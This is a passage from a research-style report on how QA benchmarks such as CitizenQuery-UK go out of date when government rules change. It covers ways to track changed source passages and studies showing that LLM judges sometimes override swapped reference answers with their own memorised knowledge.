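| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

These shares are probably too high. When people reviewed 105 of the retrieved answers, they found that about 10% were wrong, and a wrong retrieved answer usually makes a stored answer look outdated. If every wrong retrieved answer did this, the true share for Natural Questions would be about 15% of the time-sensitive questions instead of 24%.

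The BoolQ figure also conflicts with other results in the paper. GPT-4o-mini's replies matched the current answer on 78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, including 17% where they didn't match the stored one. They therefore matched both answers on 61%, but the two answers supposedly agreed on only 36%, so some of the comparisons must be wrong.

Outdated expected answers lower scores most for models that give current answers. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer more often than any of the other seven models tested, and it lost marks for doing so on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. The small Llama 3.2 3B lost marks this way on 9% to 11%.

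The overall shares are small because most of the questions are about facts that don't change. Any rule on gov.uk can change, so CitizenQuery-UK could go out of date much faster. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how fast. The published example of an expected answer was valid on 20 July 2025, more than six months before the benchmark came out. Many British tax and benefit rates changed in April 2026, two months after its release.

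### The planned updates to CitizenQuery-UK

Majithia and colleagues were developing software to publish periodic "diffs", which list only what has changed since the previous version. They also planned to repeat the data collection regularly, and the Open Data Institute promised in its announcement to keep the benchmark up to date.

No update seems to have come out. In July 2026, the Open Data Institute's page about the benchmark described the original dataset and mentioned no later version.

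An unofficial project has tracked changes to gov.uk for years, so it is feasible. *UK Government advice and publications* recorded changes to guidance, mostly about Brexit. It used git, the version-tracking tool that Majithia and colleagues mention as a model for their diffs. After several years, its developer decided git was unsuitable for this data and moved the records to a different kind of storage. The website *UK Government advice update diffs* now publishes them, and in October 2026 it was still listing changed pages, each with a time and a short description.

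Even with a list of changed pages, somebody has to work out which expected answers each edit affects, because most edits don't change the answer to a given question. Manual work can end a project like this. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* that RealTimeQA, a benchmark built from weekly news, stopped updating because manual curation cost too much.

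### Linking each answer to a snapshot and a passage

A benchmark can reduce this work by storing a snapshot of the source page and the passage that supports each expected fact. CitizenQuery-UK stores the page's address with each question, but Majithia and colleagues don't describe storing the passage.

*AI-Voyager* (2026), a system for answering questions about AI legislation, has a benchmark of 360 questions that use a frozen collection of 3,501 document versions. The evidence for an answer includes the document, its version, the page, the exact words and a hash of the page's content, which is a short code calculated from the text. If the text changes, the hash changes too, so a program can detect this without understanding the rule.

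For official guidance, the process could work like this:

1. The benchmark stores the page, the date and the passages behind each expected fact.
2. A program downloads the page every week and compares the stored passages with the new text.
3. If a passage has changed or disappeared, the program flags every question that depends on it.
4. A person or a strong model revises the affected answers, and the benchmark keeps the old ones with the dates on which they were valid.

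When the travel pass stops being free for under-18s, the program flags the price and the parent's signature because both depend on the same sentence. A reviewer changes the price and leaves the signature unchanged.

The stored passages have to include exceptions that the expected answer doesn't mention. "Apply online" depends partly on the sentence telling people with a disability benefit to apply by post. If the authority extended that exception to everyone under 18, the words "Apply online" would still be on the page, but the 17-year-old would have to apply by post.

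A new rule is harder to detect. If the authority adds a sentence requiring first-time applicants to attend an interview, no stored passage changes. A model could read each new sentence and identify which questions it affects, but it would then have to apply the conditions. The benchmark would also miss changes to other pages or to the law unless it tracked those too.

Even with these gaps, flagging could save a lot of checking. If 10% of the 2,781 gov.uk pages changed in a year, about 2,200 of CitizenQuery-UK's pairs would come from a changed page. At the $4 per answer assumed earlier, checking them would cost about $8,800 instead of $88,000 for the whole dataset. If only a quarter of those pairs depended on a changed passage, the cost would fall to about $2,200. The 10% and the quarter are only illustrations.

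Revising the expected answers means old and new scores can't be compared, just as with a live page. But the benchmark's maintainers would know which questions had changed, so they could also report a score on the unchanged ones, which would be comparable across versions.

#### Generating answers from dated records

Kim, Wang and colleagues automate the revision itself for facts that fit in a table. Their benchmark, TDBench, uses a database in which every entry has a start date and an end date. A program generates database queries, GPT-4o turns each query into a question, and running the query produces the expected answer. When someone updates the database, the questions and answers update automatically.

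A table of travel pass prices could have one row for each age group and period, so the asker's age and the date would determine the price. Updating a price would only require adding an end date to the old row and creating a new row. This would work well for fees and age limits, but less well for an exception that takes a paragraph to explain. The wording of the questions also needs checking, because GPT-4o translated only 91.5% of the queries correctly.

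### A system that keeps track of versions

*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that answers questions about Chinese official rules. National, provincial and city authorities issue these rules, and many of the documents have similar titles and wording. The right document for a question has to be in force and apply to the asker's region and circumstances.

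When the DeepKnown system receives a document, it records the issuer, the dates, the area and people covered, and which documents it replaces. It uses these records to exclude documents that don't apply, then ranks the rest by relevance. If its confidence in a record is too low, it lowers the document's ranking instead of excluding it. When a new document replaces an old one, only the link between them needs to be updated.

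Wang and colleagues compared DeepKnown with Google's Gemini File Search, to which they added no rules about versions. Both systems received about 73,000 documents and answered 200 questions. GPT-5.5 scored the replies by the share of expected points they covered. DeepKnown averaged 97.7 out of 100 and Gemini 88.1, a difference of 9.6 points (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 13.8).

The comparison doesn't show how much tracking versions helps, because the two systems also use different models, indexes and answer templates. Eight of Gemini's replies automatically scored zero because they were empty or had no citations. If all eight had received full marks, the difference would have been about 5.6 points. Wang and colleagues describe three of Gemini's wrong answers in detail but don't trace any of them to an outdated document. Both systems correctly answered another question they describe, for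 which an expired guideline had a replacement.

Their experience maintaining the questions is more relevant to a benchmark. They warn that expected answers can go out of date in ways that general annotators won't notice, for example when a point comes from a document that has since been replaced. They therefore have a program check that each source exists, is in force and covers the case. The person responsible for the service decides what counts as current and what an acceptable answer must include.

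### A judge that remembers the old rule

Even with an updated expected answer, a judge that learned the old rule in training may reject a reply that matches the new rule.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested judges by replacing correct expected answers with wrong ones. A judge that follows its instructions should accept replies that match the replacement, even if the replacement contradicts the judge's own knowledge.

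They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science). A fourth, FreshQA, supplied 452 questions sorted by how quickly their answers change. They replaced each expected answer in two ways:

- **Random swap:** another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For the question about the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, Gianluigi Buffon becomes Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer.
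- **Plausible swap:** a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. Here, Buffon becomes Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

For each question, GPT-4o wrote one reply that agreed with the original answer and one that agreed with the replacement. The judges graded both replies against the original answer and then against the replacement. Each time, they should have accepted one reply and rejected the other, so a judge that rejected everything would be 50% accurate.

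The 13 judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. The table shows the accuracy of eight of them on the science questions. The two "original" columns differ because they use different mismatched replies.

| Judge | Original answer (random test) | Random swap | Original answer (plausible test) | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
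| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 98.7% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 73.2% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 84.7% | 69.1% |

GPT-4o was 49.8% accurate after random swaps because it rejected almost every reply, accepting only 14% of those that matched the replacement answer. GPT-5 made few mistakes, mostly by accepting replies that gave the original answer.

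The accuracy drops were smaller on the other datasets. GPT-4o lost 27 points on PopQA and 33 on FreshQA after random swaps, compared with 49 on the science questions.

#### Why judges ignore the expected answer

Lee and colleagues found several signs that the judges were relying on memory. In one test, they took questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original expected answer and made the judge's answer the expected one. The judge was about as accurate with the replacement as with the original, so it could follow an unusual expected answer as long as that answer matched its own.

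The drop was also larger when the replacement was a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was someone obscure. It was smaller for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges have weaker beliefs about fast-changing facts and so are more likely to follow the expected answer.

#### Can better instructions fix it?

GPT-4o was prompted in four other ways. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy it lost when the expected answers were replaced.

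| Prompt | Science, random | Science, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Told to use only the expected answer | 34.1 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Given examples with swapped answers | 49.2 | 26.6 | 28.4 | 9.2 |
| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| Told to reason several times, then take a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 39.6 | 1.9 |

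Telling GPT-4o to ignore its own knowledge helped with random swaps but made little difference with plausible ones. Having it reason before giving a verdict helped with plausible swaps but made its verdicts on random swaps in science questions much worse. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one after a random swap. In all of them, GPT-4o had explicitly used its own knowledge to overrule the expected answer. For example, when the expected answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* was changed to Bing Russell, GPT-4o rejected a reply naming him because the correct answer "should be Shere Khan".

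### Are stronger judges safer?

GPT-5's results suggest that a strong judge largely avoids this problem, but Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, warn that stronger models could make it worse. They compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 50 replies with those of human annotators. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.79 out of 1 between GPT-4o and the annotators and 0.90 between the annotators.

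In one of the disagreements, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the expected answer was yes. The source passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The reply repeated this advice and said that most toothaches can be treated at home, which matched the expected answer. GPT-4o rejected the reply because the advice was dangerous, as a medical adviser sensibly would, although its job as judge was only to compare the two answers.

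The warning about stronger models comes from a revised version of the paper, in which Sun, Bai and Dredze added GPT-5.2. They tested how it answered questions about passages that matched or contradicted what it had learned in training, but didn't test it as a judge. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradictory passages than on matching ones, the largest drop of the six models.

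But in one test, GPT-5.2 also relied too much on a passage it was told to ignore. Asked to answer from memory, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it.

Lee and colleagues provide better evidence about judges because they tested judging directly, with far more examples. The two studies also used different tasks. Comparing a short reply with a short expected answer requires less interpretation than answering a question from a passage full of strange claims. GPT-5 is therefore a much safer judge than GPT-4o for short answers, but this may not hold for longer texts or for GPT-5.2.

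A larger model isn't necessarily safer either. After random swaps on the science questions, Llama 3.3 70B did worse than Llama 3.1 8B. Training a model to reason seems to matter more, since the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B scored 85.2% and the ordinary version 49.3%. But the reasoning version of the much smaller Qwen3 4B reached only 58.3%. Anyone building a benchmark can run the swap test on its judge before using it, with invented changes to the benchmark's rules.

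### What this means for a rule change

A real rule change usually resembles a plausible swap more than a random one. For example, a judge whose training data lists a pass as free is unlikely to treat a £10 charge as absurd. Fees also change often, which should lower the judge's confidence in the old one. The risk is probably greatest for well-known rules that have stayed the same for years, such as the minimum driving age.

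FreshQA's plausible swaps are therefore the closest comparison. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 20% of the replies that matched the replacement answer, compared with 3% of those that matched the original. At those rates, a fully up-to-date model would lose roughly two extra points if a tenth of a benchmark's rules had changed since the judge's training. It could lose up to ten if those expected answers were left outdated. GPT-5 accepted every reply that matched the replacement and less than 1% of those that gave the original answer.

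The main problem with Llama 3.1 8B, the judge in CitizenQuery-UK, is instead that it is too lenient. In the same test, after the swap, it accepted 34% of the replies that gave the original answer. But it also accepted 31% of the plausible wrong replies before the swap, when the expected answer was still correct. Updating CitizenQuery-UK's expected answers therefore might not stop it from accepting old prices. However, Lee and colleagues had it grade whole replies, while CitizenQuery-UK has it check one claim at a time.

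The judge may instead have learned the new rule while the expected answer is out of date. It may then accept a correct reply that it should reject under its instructions. The reply gets a fairer score, but the benchmark's maintainers may not notice that the expected answer is outdated. Replacing the judge with a newer model could change the scores even if the questions, expected answers and replies stayed the same.

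#### Would a judge reading the page have the same problem?

A judge that reads the live page may still have learned the old rule in training. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that every model they tested did worse when it had to answer from a passage that contradicted what it had learned. The contradiction made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. A judge may therefore find the new price on the page but use the old rule to work out what a 17-year-old pays. Making it quote the relevant rule first might help.

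Models followed the passage more closely when the prompt repeated it or explained why it contradicted what they had learned in training. A benchmark could similarly give the judge a note with the date of the change and the old rule, such as "Under-18s pay £10 from 1 October 2026; before that the pass was free". This would explain why the price differs from what the judge learned in training. Neither study tested such a note on a judge.

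A judge that follows the text closely needs a current copy of it. BoolQ's questions come with passages, many of them old. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the current answer 4 percentage points more often than the stored one when it answered without the passage, but matched the stored answer 15 points more often when it had the passage. Some of the matches are unreliable, as described above, but seven of the eight models shifted towards the stored answers when given the passages. A judge with an old snapshot of the travel pass page could likewise reject the £10 price even if it had learned the new rule in training.
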